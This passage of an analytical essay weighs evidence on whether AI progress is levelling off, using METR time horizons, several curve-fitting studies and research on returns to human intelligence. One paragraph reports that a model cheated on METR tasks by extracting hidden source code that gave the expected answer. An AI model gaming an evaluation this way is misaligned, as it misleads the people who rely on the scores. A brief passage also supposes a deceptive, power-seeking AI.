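So the record was compatible both with a plateau at tasks shorter than one month and with growth to 125-year tasks by the end of the decade. A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour the exponential or a slightly faster curve. The four trends still fitted about equally well once the analysis included the older systems.

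Equal multiples on METR's scale may not be equal amounts of progress either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that growth has been exponential. If anything, their result makes the later part of the record more impressive, because time horizons kept growing quickly even after passing 30 minutes.

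### The Pennsylvania preprint

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's data did not support exponential growth. METR had said that a sigmoid fitted to its data would have an inflection point far in the future, but it had given no figures for this. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* tested the claim on the 15 systems that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. It fitted the curve

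h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The constants δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and position of the curve, and γ is its ceiling. The inflection point, 6 June 2025, fell eight months before the preprint's date.

The preprint shows the ceiling in a chart but gives no number for it. It can be estimated roughly, because a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. METR's readings on either side of the inflection date were 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July, according to tdko, a contributor to the forum LessWrong. The fitted curve's typical error was about five minutes, so it must have passed close to those readings, which puts the ceiling between about three hours and three hours forty minutes.

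The choice of error measure strongly affected the fit. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a doubling from one minute to two counts as much as a doubling from one hour to two. The Pennsylvania curve minimises squared errors in the time horizon itself. A curve that is wrong by a factor of two misses a one-minute system by about a minute and a two-hour system by an hour or more, so the handful of systems from 2025 determined almost the entire fit. Measured in minutes, progress since September 2024 looked like a straight line, which a sigmoid can match because its middle is nearly straight.

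Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last system in the dataset came out. METR estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, which was above the ceiling, though the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released within days of the preprint, reached about 12 hours. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) said the new releases had effectively debunked the preprint "in real time". By May 2026, METR could give only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, of 16 hours.

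These readings refute the fitted ceiling, but the preprint also contains a second model that predicted a later plateau. In that model, a system's time horizon is the product of a base ability, which comes from pretraining, and a reasoning ability, which developers began to train in 2024. Each follows its own sigmoid, with an inflection point on 21 November 2024 for the base ability and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning ability. Their product stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. But actual systems had overtaken both the model's curve and METR's exponential by then. Doubling GPT-5's August 2025 time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes every seven months gives about seven hours in July 2026, less than half of Mythos Preview's reading.

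Ge and the Bastanis admitted that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them and that their models had more adjustable constants than METR's. Their later paper, *Position*, for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, repeats the claim that the inflection point has passed and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### Technologies that flatten one after another

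The preprint's more durable argument is that a series of plateaus can look like an exponential. When total capability is the product of several components, its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Suppose four technologies each contribute 25 percentage points to a growth rate of 100% a year. If one levels off, total growth falls to 75%, and it reaches zero only when all four have levelled off. The preprint proves a version of this for any number of evenly spaced sigmoids. A new technology can also raise the growth rate again, as reasoning apparently did in 2024.

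Aircraft speed records have a similar history. In a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes three or four generations of engine. Engineers improved each type until it approached its limits, then replaced it with a better one. The sequence ended at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next type.

This history weakens a common argument for levelling off and a common argument against it. Evidence that one method, such as making pretraining runs larger, has stopped yielding gains does not show that capability will level off, because another method may take over. But a smooth overall trend does not guarantee that another method exists. The preprint reasonably leaves that question to people who know the technology, because a curve fitted to release dates cannot answer it.

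### The 22% estimate

Alexander proposes that people who don't think they understand what drives AI progress should default to Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and gives a 22% chance that it ends within the next two years.

The arithmetic is right. Suppose we are equally likely to observe a trend at any point in its lifetime. The chance that a trend that has lasted t years will last at least another s years is then t/(t + s), so the chance that it ends sooner is s/(t + s). A seven-year-old trend therefore has a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within two years and a 5/12 (42%) chance of ending within five.

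The words "on average" are less accurate. The chance of lasting at least seven more years is 7/14, so seven years is the median remaining life. The mean is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long lifetimes, which dominate the average. The difference matters because a steeper curve of the same family, with survival chance (t/(t + s))², does have a mean of seven more years. Its median is only 2.9 years, and its chance of an end within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. Alexander says he doesn't know what assuming this kind of distribution means for AI.

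The result also depends on when the trend began. Counting from OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018 gives a 20% chance of a change within two years. Alexander's rule, however, is to count from the last time the trend changed shape. If that was the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024, the trend was about 1.7 years old when he wrote, and the chance rises to 54%. But the formula gives the chance of any change in the trend, not just a plateau, and the next change could be an acceleration, as the one in 2024 was.

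Another weakness is that the rule, by design, leaves out what we know about the process. For example, growth in hardware spending will be difficult to sustain, which is a good reason to expect a change sooner than age alone would suggest. Alexander accepts that knowledge of the process is a better guide than the rule, and offers the 22% only to people who treat AI as a black box. For them, it is a fair reply to anyone confident that a plateau is imminent, although 22% is not a small chance.

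### Epoch's comparison of curve shapes

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up or slowed down on four measures. The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined scale like that of Ho and colleagues. The others were the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index based on several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of writing code for unusual machine-learning problems.

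Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest-growing was a straight line and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of the record and checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the procedure. This is a much better test than the Pennsylvania preprint's, because a curve with many adjustable constants can fit past data closely and still predict badly, and Epoch's test scores only the predictions.

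Progress had clearly accelerated on the first three measures. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also predicted progress well, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Systems taking this test have only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. The test also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of speed hard to detect. Scores still rose steadily, so the result is evidence against a general acceleration but does not suggest a plateau.

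None of Epoch's eight curves has a ceiling. One of them, a line with a bend, could represent a slowdown, and it would probably have predicted best if progress had already slowed sharply. The study is therefore good evidence that progress on three of the measures was not slowing by April 2026, but it provides little evidence about whether there is a ceiling at a higher level.

A later estimate also points to acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic from November 2026, which found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence includes models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on public models alone, one could still describe the trend as a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace.

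### Tests with a maximum score

Yearly gains on a test with a maximum score, such as MMLU, can shrink quickly even when ability rises at a constant rate. Suppose the questions are all equally hard and a system's ability rises by one unit a year. If its chance of a correct answer follows a logistic curve and starts at 50%, its scores over the next five years are 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. The yearly gain falls from 23 points to about one.

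Models are already scoring near the maximum on tests much newer than MMLU. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's September 2026 model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Later models can gain almost nothing on either. These scores depend on the software around the model. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored only 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the neutral software that any developer's model can use.

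METR's time horizon has no maximum, but any set of tasks has a longest task. Once a system completes most of the long ones, METR cannot locate the length at which the system would fail half the time, so the estimate becomes imprecise instead of levelling off. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extended to over 20 hours and why Mythos Preview received only a lower bound. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with the set of tasks METR used in the first half of 2026.

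### Earlier predictions of a plateau

In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that making models larger would not by itself give them genuine understanding or make them reliable. GPT-4 appeared a year later and did far better than its predecessors on most tests, which counted against the claim in the title, though his criticism about reliability held up for longer.

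By late 2024, many people in the industry thought that larger pretraining runs were bringing disappointing gains, the apparent wall that Brookings describes. They may have been right about pretraining. The Pennsylvania preprint's estimate for base ability, which has an inflection point in November 2024, is consistent with that view. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning model that September, and progress sped up on most of Epoch's measures.

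METR's time horizon rose from 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in just under four months, a rate of doubling every six and a half months, which almost exactly matches the long-run trend. Newport nevertheless judged in August 2025 that GPT-5 was no great advance. When developers release models every few months, each step can look modest even though the trend has not slowed. By the end of November, the time horizon had doubled from GPT-5's level.

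Including the Pennsylvania preprint, that makes four predictions or reports of a plateau in four years, and rapid progress continued after each one. Alexander gives similar cases from other fields, such as forecasters who predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level off. These failures show that people have been bad at timing the end of a trend. They are weaker evidence that no end is near, because even when a trend does eventually stop, all but the last prediction of its end will have been wrong.

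*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* observes that a failure is evidence about one model on one date, while later models generally keep the abilities of earlier ones and add to them. A list of things AI could not do in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to where AI capability will level off.

### Where progress looks slower

A system still fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, which would be unacceptable in most jobs. At a stricter 80% success rate, the newer Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of only 27 minutes, slightly below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

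That comparison may be mostly noise. For each system, METR separately estimates how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and a small change in steepness moves the 80% figure a great deal. When Nguyen and Fithian used the same steepness for every system, they predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. If the steepness is the same, the 80% time horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% one, and both double at the same pace. Requiring a higher success rate would then delay every milestone without slowing the trend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that METR's 80% figures are about ten times too high. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own model gave figures about twice as high as METR's. Even the tenfold correction would shift most forecasts by only about a year.

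Measurement problems are more serious for the longest tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The same statistician recalled hearing that, for tasks with both figures, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Random errors would partly cancel out, but if METR overestimates long tasks in particular, the recent trend looks steeper than it is, since only recent systems can complete them. Analytical choices also affect the results. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) corrected an error that had raised some recent readings by up to 20%.

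Cheating also makes progress harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so the estimate is of little use for judging whether progress has slowed.

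In November 2026, METR replaced much of this evidence with results from a larger set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and noted in the title that those capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models complete tasks that would take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, the same pace as at the start of 2026. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets, but on these figures the slowdown had not yet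 begun.

Progress is much slower when systems cannot write out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested how well they answer questions immediately. Tested this way, GPT-5.5 has a time horizon of about three minutes, and the time horizon of frontier models has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. This suggests that much of the faster growth comes from longer reasoning and the ability to work in many steps. But annual doubling is still exponential growth, so even this measure shows no levelling off.

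The best evidence for slowing comes from real work. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean a system can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its estimates of how long people take are closer to the times of a new hire who doesn't know the project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with OpenAI's published data on its own research tasks. The length of the tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Naam thinks that benchmarks favour neat tasks because they are easy to score, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening.

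Four months at one company is a short record, and results below a very steep forecast can still show growth. Staff may also hand over harder work as the systems improve, which would hold success rates down. But Naam's explanation fits METR's results on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tests are new, so they show only that judgement is weak in current systems. METR would have to repeat them on several generations of models to find out whether judgement is improving.

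## Whether more intelligence stops paying among humans

Some writers look to differences in human intelligence for evidence of how much a more capable AI could achieve in the world, which even a perfect record of AI progress would not show. They argue that because very intelligent people do not run the world, intelligence beyond some point must add little power. If the same holds for machines, AI could become much more intelligent than any person without becoming much more powerful.

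The political writer Richard Hanania made this case in a 2023 essay on diminishing returns to intelligence. In an email exchange that followed, he suggested to the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker that debates about the g factor had misled people. The g factor is a statistical summary of the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Hanania has no doubt that it is real among humans, but he thinks it has encouraged people to imagine a single linear scale running through all species and on to machines. Pinker had already objected, in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, to treating intelligence as an elixir that can solve any problem. His objection resembles Chilson and Schwitzgebel's. If intelligence is many abilities, "more intelligence" has no definite meaning, but then the idea of a single point at which its returns run out has no definite meaning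 either.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, then both computer scientists at Harvard, gave a more specific version in a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They think extra information-processing power helps much less with long-term strategy than with shorter, well-defined tasks. If human brains had not yet reached the point of diminishing returns, they argue, people with much better brains than average would have a distinct advantage as chief executives and political leaders. Barak and Edelman see no sign of such an advantage, though they expect extra ability to matter more for mathematicians. They think a deceptive and power-seeking AI that planned no better than people would be one more such actor among the many that already exist.

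The blogger Curtis Yarvin goes further in *The diminishing returns of intelligence*. He thinks the smartest people alive are already close to the point where more intelligence adds little, and concludes that there is no AI risk. He argues partly that intelligence cannot make up for missing information. This limit applies to reasoning in general, and we could not detect it from human test scores.

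### IQ as a rank

Nearly all the evidence on this question uses IQ or a similar measure. An IQ test gives a raw score, such as the number of correct answers. The test's publisher works out what share of people of the same age score lower, then converts that share to a score on a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who scores higher than 84% of people their age is one standard deviation above the mean and has an IQ of 115. Scoring higher than 97.7% gives an IQ of 130, and higher than 99.87% gives 145.

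An IQ is therefore a rank written in a different form. Unlike height or weight, it has no zero, so a person with an IQ of 130 is not 30% more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100. The size of the population also limits how high the scale goes. The highest-ranked of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the mean, and on a normal curve only about one person in 10 to the power 784 would score that high. Barak and Edelman admit they cannot rule out that something changes at an IQ of 1,000 or its equivalent. But no equivalent exists, because the scale only compares people with other people.

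Equal steps in IQ also need not be equal steps in ability. Suppose people with IQs of 100, 115 and 130 solve 10, 20 and 40 problems an hour. If they solved 10, 15 and 17 instead, their ranks would be the same and so would their IQs. If an employer paid a fixed amount per problem, a graph of pay against IQ would curve upwards in the first case and flatten in the second, even though the employer rewards ability the same way in both.

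So a bend in such a graph is weak evidence of diminishing returns. A graph that goes completely flat is better evidence, because if people with IQs of 130 and 145 earn the same on average, stretching the IQ scale won't make their earnings differ.

### Chief executives and the arithmetic of selection

The best data on chief executives come from Sweden, where young men used to take an ability test for compulsory military service. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer (2018) linked the results of more than a million men to their later careers. The median chief executive of a large company ranked in the top 17% for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. The executives were more unusual in their other traits, and the median executive ranked in the top 5% on a combination of cognitive ability, height and a psychologist's assessment of personality.

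These figures agree with Barak and Edelman's description of chief executives as only about one standard deviation above the mean. We should expect averages like this even if ability never stops helping, so they don't show that it stops helping at around that level.

To see why, suppose success depends partly on ability and partly on everything else, such as ambition, health, family connections and luck. Suppose also that ability and success both follow normal curves, with a correlation of r. Each extra IQ point then adds the same amount to expected success, however high the IQ, so there are no diminishing returns. The average ability of any group picked for its success is r times its average success, with both measured in standard deviations above the mean.

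The most successful 0.1% of people average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in success. If ability and success have a correlation of 0.5, these people average 1.68 standard deviations above the mean in ability, or an IQ of 125. If the correlation is 0.3, they average 1.01 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of 115.

| Most successful | Average IQ if r = 0.3 | Average IQ if r = 0.5 |
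|---|---|---|
| 10% | 108 | 113 |
| 1% | 112 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 115 | 125 |
| One in a million | 122 | 137 |

The averages are modest because very high ability is rare. If IQ and success have a correlation of 0.5, a person's chance of reaching the top 0.1% in success is about 0.02% at an IQ of 100, 0.14% at 115, 0.8% at 130 and 3.3% at 145. The chance still rises about fourfold from 130 to 145. But people with IQs near 115 are so much more common that only about one in fifteen of the most successful has an IQ of 145 or more.

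The Swedish executives' median of 114 is close to what the model gives for the top 0.1% with a correlation of 0.3, so it is compatible with steady returns to ability but doesn't prove them. Adams and colleagues also found that executives of larger companies tended to have stronger traits than executives of smaller ones, which suggests that these traits had not stopped mattering.

Very large companies don't recruit their chief executives from the most intelligent one in ten thousand people, though a country has only a hundred or so such companies and they could easily do it. Someone could take this as a sign that intelligence isn't so valuable, but it is evidence that boards also want other things, such as experience and skill with people. The best candidate overall will rarely be the one with the highest test score. Many of the most able people also prefer other work, such as research.

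### Top earners in Sweden and Finland

One large study of pay provides better evidence for a plateau. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the military test results of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages, averaged over eleven years around the age of 40. Ability and wages were strongly related overall, but above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

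Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. For example, differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their ability (Linköping University, 2023).

The normal-curve model cannot produce this result. A correlation of about 0.375 between ability and earnings would put the top 1% of earners one standard deviation above the mean in ability, as in Sweden. But it would put men at the 90th percentile of earnings only about half a standard deviation above the mean, so average ability should rise by about another half a standard deviation between there and the top 1%.

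Even so, the flat part of the curve may have little to do with returns to intelligence. Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how able people are at each level of pay, while the argument about diminishing returns concerns how much people earn at each level of ability. These two curves can have very different shapes. Suppose each IQ point adds the same amount to everyone's pay, and a random 1% of people also receive a windfall that lifts them above everybody else. The top 1% of earners would then have an average IQ of 100, far below that of the people just under them in pay, even though an extra IQ point still adds the same amount to pay at every level of IQ.

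Keuschnigg and colleagues drew on more realistic models that Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published in 2012. A blog post, *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, describes them. In one, agents with different levels of skill go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next more likely. Very skilled agents do well, but there are few of them, and early luck can't improve their results by much. Moderately skilled agents are far more numerous, so those who had a lucky start come to dominate the top. As a result, the most successful agents are less skilled on average than those who did fairly well. In the second model, large random variation in results has a similar effect. Extra skill still helps the agent who has it in both models.

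Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected a plateau for much the same reasons. They thought that, at the top, family background and lucky breaks early in a career would matter more than ability. Bol says in a University of Amsterdam announcement (2023) that luck probably plays a major role. The study's data do not measure luck directly, but if this explanation is right, the plateau reflects how Swedish men reach the best-paid jobs.

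The flattening may also be peculiar to Sweden. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023), a preliminary draft written in reply, repeats the analysis on Finnish conscripts. Its strictest sample contains 336,000 men with a test score and recorded earnings for every year from age 35 to 45. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish curve looks almost identical to the Swedish one. But where the Swedish curve flattens, the Finnish curve gets steeper. Between the 80th and 90th percentiles of earnings, men's average percentile on the test rises by 8 points. Between the 90th percentile and the top, it rises by another 12 points, to the 80th percentile.

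Terviö also drew the graph the other way round, with average earnings at each level of ability. This version is more relevant to diminishing returns, and it shows none. Earnings rise almost in a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of test scores, and then slightly faster.

Terviö could not explain why the two countries differ. Swedish and Finnish records may separate wages from investment income in different ways, which would mainly affect the rich, or future top earners in Sweden may have put less effort into the test. The Finnish statistical office also replaces the highest wages with a single typical figure, but that should make the Finnish curve look flatter at the top, so it can't explain why the curve is steeper.

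Both armies' standard summaries of the test sort men into nine bands, and the top band begins at an IQ of about 126. A man with an IQ of 130 therefore receives the same grade as one with 160, which makes the summaries of little use for studying exceptional ability. Terviö repeated his analysis with finer scores and got a very similar curve, but only a few of the men can have had exceptionally high scores.

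### Managers who are too clever for their staff

John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton (2017) gave a short intelligence test to 379 mid-level managers in private companies and asked people who worked with them to rate their leadership. After allowing for personality, age, sex, company and country, they found that ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then declined.

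Simonton had predicted a peak of this kind in 1985. He theorized that people find it hard to follow a leader whose thinking is too far above their own, so the best-regarded leader should be about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. Yarvin similarly claims, without giving a source, that an army commander's IQ should be no more than one standard deviation above that of his subordinates.

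If Simonton is right, the peak depends on the followers' intelligence. A group with an average IQ of 100 would rate leaders with an IQ of about 118 most highly, while a group averaging 115 would prefer an IQ of about 133. The decline above 120 would then come from the gap between leader and followers. The study also measured only how colleagues saw the managers, not how well their decisions turned out. With only 379 managers in the sample, few can have been far above the peak, so the size of the decline is quite uncertain.

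### Ability across the whole population

For decades, researchers have looked for a threshold beyond which ability stops helping, especially in work on creativity. Some put it at an IQ of about 120, according to *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*. Wai and Brown (2021) reviewed this literature in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* and found little support for a threshold. Several of the studies that reported one had small samples, and they disagreed on where it was. Larger studies generally found none. The psychologist J. P. Guilford, who popularised the idea, could not find a threshold in his own data.

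*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) is the broadest test. It used four studies that followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain from youth into adult life, and examined outcomes in education, work, health and social life. For most outcomes, a straight line described the relationship with ability about as well as a curve. The line explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the differences between people, depending on the outcome, and a curve explained another 0.1% on average. The paper found no threshold above which more ability stopped helping, and no outcome for which high ability was reliably a disadvantage.

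The 25.6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, so the strongest of these links is about as strong as the higher of the two correlations in the worked example, and most are weaker. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychological surveys, likewise found only small differences between low, average and high IQ groups in how strongly ability was associated with various outcomes. The one exception was a score for being a good employee.

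Samples of the general population contain few people with very high IQs. Of the 48,558 people Brown, Wai and Chabris studied, about 4,400 should have IQs above 120, but only about 65 should be above 145. Their study therefore provides strong evidence against a plateau at 120 but rather little evidence about one at 150.

### Differences within the top 1%

Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971 to follow people of very high ability. Its researchers looked for children of 12 or 13 who ranked near the top on ordinary school tests, and gave them the SAT, an American university entrance exam intended for people four or five years older. Ordinary tests were too easy to tell these children apart. The study has followed more than 5,000 people, in groups ranging from roughly the top 1% to the top 0.01%.

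Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, argue that earlier research found thresholds because of poor design. They say a fair test needs an ability measure hard enough to separate people within the top 1%, a large sample, outcomes that include several rare achievements, and enough years for people to develop expertise. In their view, over a third of the range of human ability lies within the top 1%.

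They divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1%, into quarters by their childhood test scores and compared the quarters' achievements more than 25 years later. RIOT IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence*, a page by a company that sells an IQ test, lists the results. The odds of an achievement are the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it.

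| Achievement | Odds in the top quarter relative to the bottom quarter |
|---|---|
| Doctorate | 3.56 |
| Income in the top 5% | 2.31 |
| Patent | 3.01 |
| Literary or scholarly publication | 4.55 to 4.97 |

Comparisons further up the scale show the same pattern. Lubinski and Benbow report in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* that 30% of participants who scored at least 500 on either part of the SAT at about age 12 (the top 1 in 200) later earned doctorates. Among those who scored at least 700 (the top 1 in 10,000), 50% did.

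University careers show a similar difference. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) followed 1,650 people from the top 1% for about four decades, and 4.1% of them had tenure at a major research university. *Who rises to the top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) followed 320 people from the top 1 in 10,000. By age 38, more than a decade younger than the first group, 7.5% of them had tenure at a research-intensive university.

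Greater ability kept improving people's chances of success, but even exceptional ability was far from enough to ensure it. More than half of the 320 had no doctorate, 85% had no patent, and few were among the people who run the world.

These studies don't prove that ability caused the later success. Able children may come from families that would have helped them anyway, and the project gave many participants faster or more advanced teaching. A high SAT score can also help a student get into a better university. Hauser, drawing mainly on a long-running study of people from Wisconsin, argues that ability affects economic success almost entirely through schooling. He finds that IQ has little influence on job performance, earnings or wealth among people with equal education.

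Ability seems to matter more than that in science, at least near the top. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* followed 1,586 people from the top 1% and compared those with the same highest degree. Among people with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates alike, the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with their SAT mathematics score at age 13. Lubinski and Benbow add that similar differences remain after also allowing for the quality of the university attended. So schooling does not explain the whole effect, though differences in motivation or family support might explain some of the rest.

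### From people to machines

Even if returns to intelligence did flatten among people, it would be a large step to conclude that they flatten for AI. Barak and Edelman's critics object that the gap between the most and least intelligent people may be small compared with the full range of possible intelligence. When contestants are nearly equal in intelligence, luck and other traits decide who wins, even if a much more intelligent contestant would almost always win.

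The arithmetic of correlation supports this objection. Suppose ability and success correlate at 0.3 among people, so that ability accounts for 9% of the variation in success. If ability varied ten times as widely, while luck and everything else varied as before and each unit of ability had the same effect, the correlation would rise to about 0.95. A weak correlation in human data may therefore reflect how similar people are in ability rather than how little ability can achieve. The calculation assumes that the effect of ability stays constant far outside the human range, which nobody has shown.

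Barak and Edelman give a theoretical reason to expect no sudden change above the human range. Once a machine passes a fairly low level of complexity, it is universal, meaning it can run any program given enough time and memory. They see no second threshold of this kind above it. But universal machines can differ enormously in how quickly they find a good answer, and success in business or war often depends on finding one before a competitor does. Their argument makes a sudden jump less likely but doesn't rule out steady gains, which wouldn't require a second threshold.

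Successful people can also use the intelligence of others. A chief executive with an IQ of 114 can employ engineers, lawyers and scientists who score far higher, and the company benefits from their ability even though the executive makes the decisions. The executive's score is therefore weak evidence of how much intelligence the company needs. The example does show that people can direct others who are more intelligent than they are. This offers some encouragement to people who hope that AI will remain a tool, since owners might direct more intelligent machines in the same way. The comparison is weaker for systems that don't reliably follow instructions, because companies rely on contracts, wages and laws that human employees have reasons to respect.

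The benefit of greater ability also differs between pay, power and discovery. Within the top 1%, the advantage of the highest quarter was about twice as large for publications as for high income. Terviö cites Finnish research in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of men who scored below the median. Inventors often receive only a small part of what their work is worth to others, so their income can understate what their ability achieved. Powerful positions are limited in number. If every candidate for head of government became more intelligent, the office would still go to only one of them.

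This difference could support the window argument. If extra intelligence helps a great deal with science but only a little with acquiring power, AI might become very useful well before it could dominate people. Barak and Edelman's essay suggests this. But catastrophic harm does not require leadership ability, since someone could misuse a scientific discovery to make a weapon. Extra intelligence that improves research therefore moves AI towards the dangerous level as well as the useful one.

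The human studies also cannot measure the value of the faster processing and exact copying that Genewein and colleagues expect of digital systems, because they compare people who think at roughly the same speed and cannot copy themselves.

The human data can estimate the value of small differences in intelligence within a society of similar minds. They suggest that an AI system slightly better than the best human researchers would have a real advantage in research and probably a smaller one in earning money or leading organisations. They show no sign that more intelligence stops helping at an IQ of 120, or anywhere within the top 1% of people. They provide no estimate for a system well beyond the human range.

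## Whether human minds are close to an upper limit

François Chollet doubts that any mind could be much more intelligent than the cleverest people. In posts from March 2026, which Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an optimum, rather than a quantity that could grow forever. He compares raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. He thinks clever people fall slightly short of the optimum and that further improvement becomes marginal at some point.

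Most arguments for a plateau give no reason why it should come near the human level. Chollet's does.

### What the ratio measures

Chollet defined the ratio in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Leaving out some weights, a system's intelligence is the average over many tasks of

G / (P + E)

where G is how far the task goes beyond anything the system has already met, P is the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is the experience it needed to reach a given level of skill. Skill alone earns nothing. If two people with almost no relevant knowledge reach the same standard at a new game, one after 10 hours and the other after 1,000, the faster learner's ratio is about a hundred times higher.

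Some famous AI systems do badly on this measure. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 needed 45,000 years of play, according to *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), while professionals need fewer than ten.

A guessing game shows what an optimum means here. One player thinks of a number from 1 to 1,000, and the other asks yes-or-no questions. Each answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so ten questions are always enough, and no strategy guarantees success with nine. A person who halves the range with each question is already playing optimally, and a far greater mind would still need ten questions to be sure of the answer. Learning has a similar limit, because no learner can extract more information from experience than it contains.

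But the ratio has no term for computation. In many of the ciphers that protect online payments, the public key determines the secret key. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out the secret key without further data, but nobody can do the calculation in practice. The rules of chess likewise determine the best move in every position, so a perfect learner who knew the rules would need no practice, while people practise for years. Measured by experience alone, people are far from optimal at chess. If people are close to an optimum, it must be the best that a brain with limited time and memory can do, and more computing power would raise that optimum.

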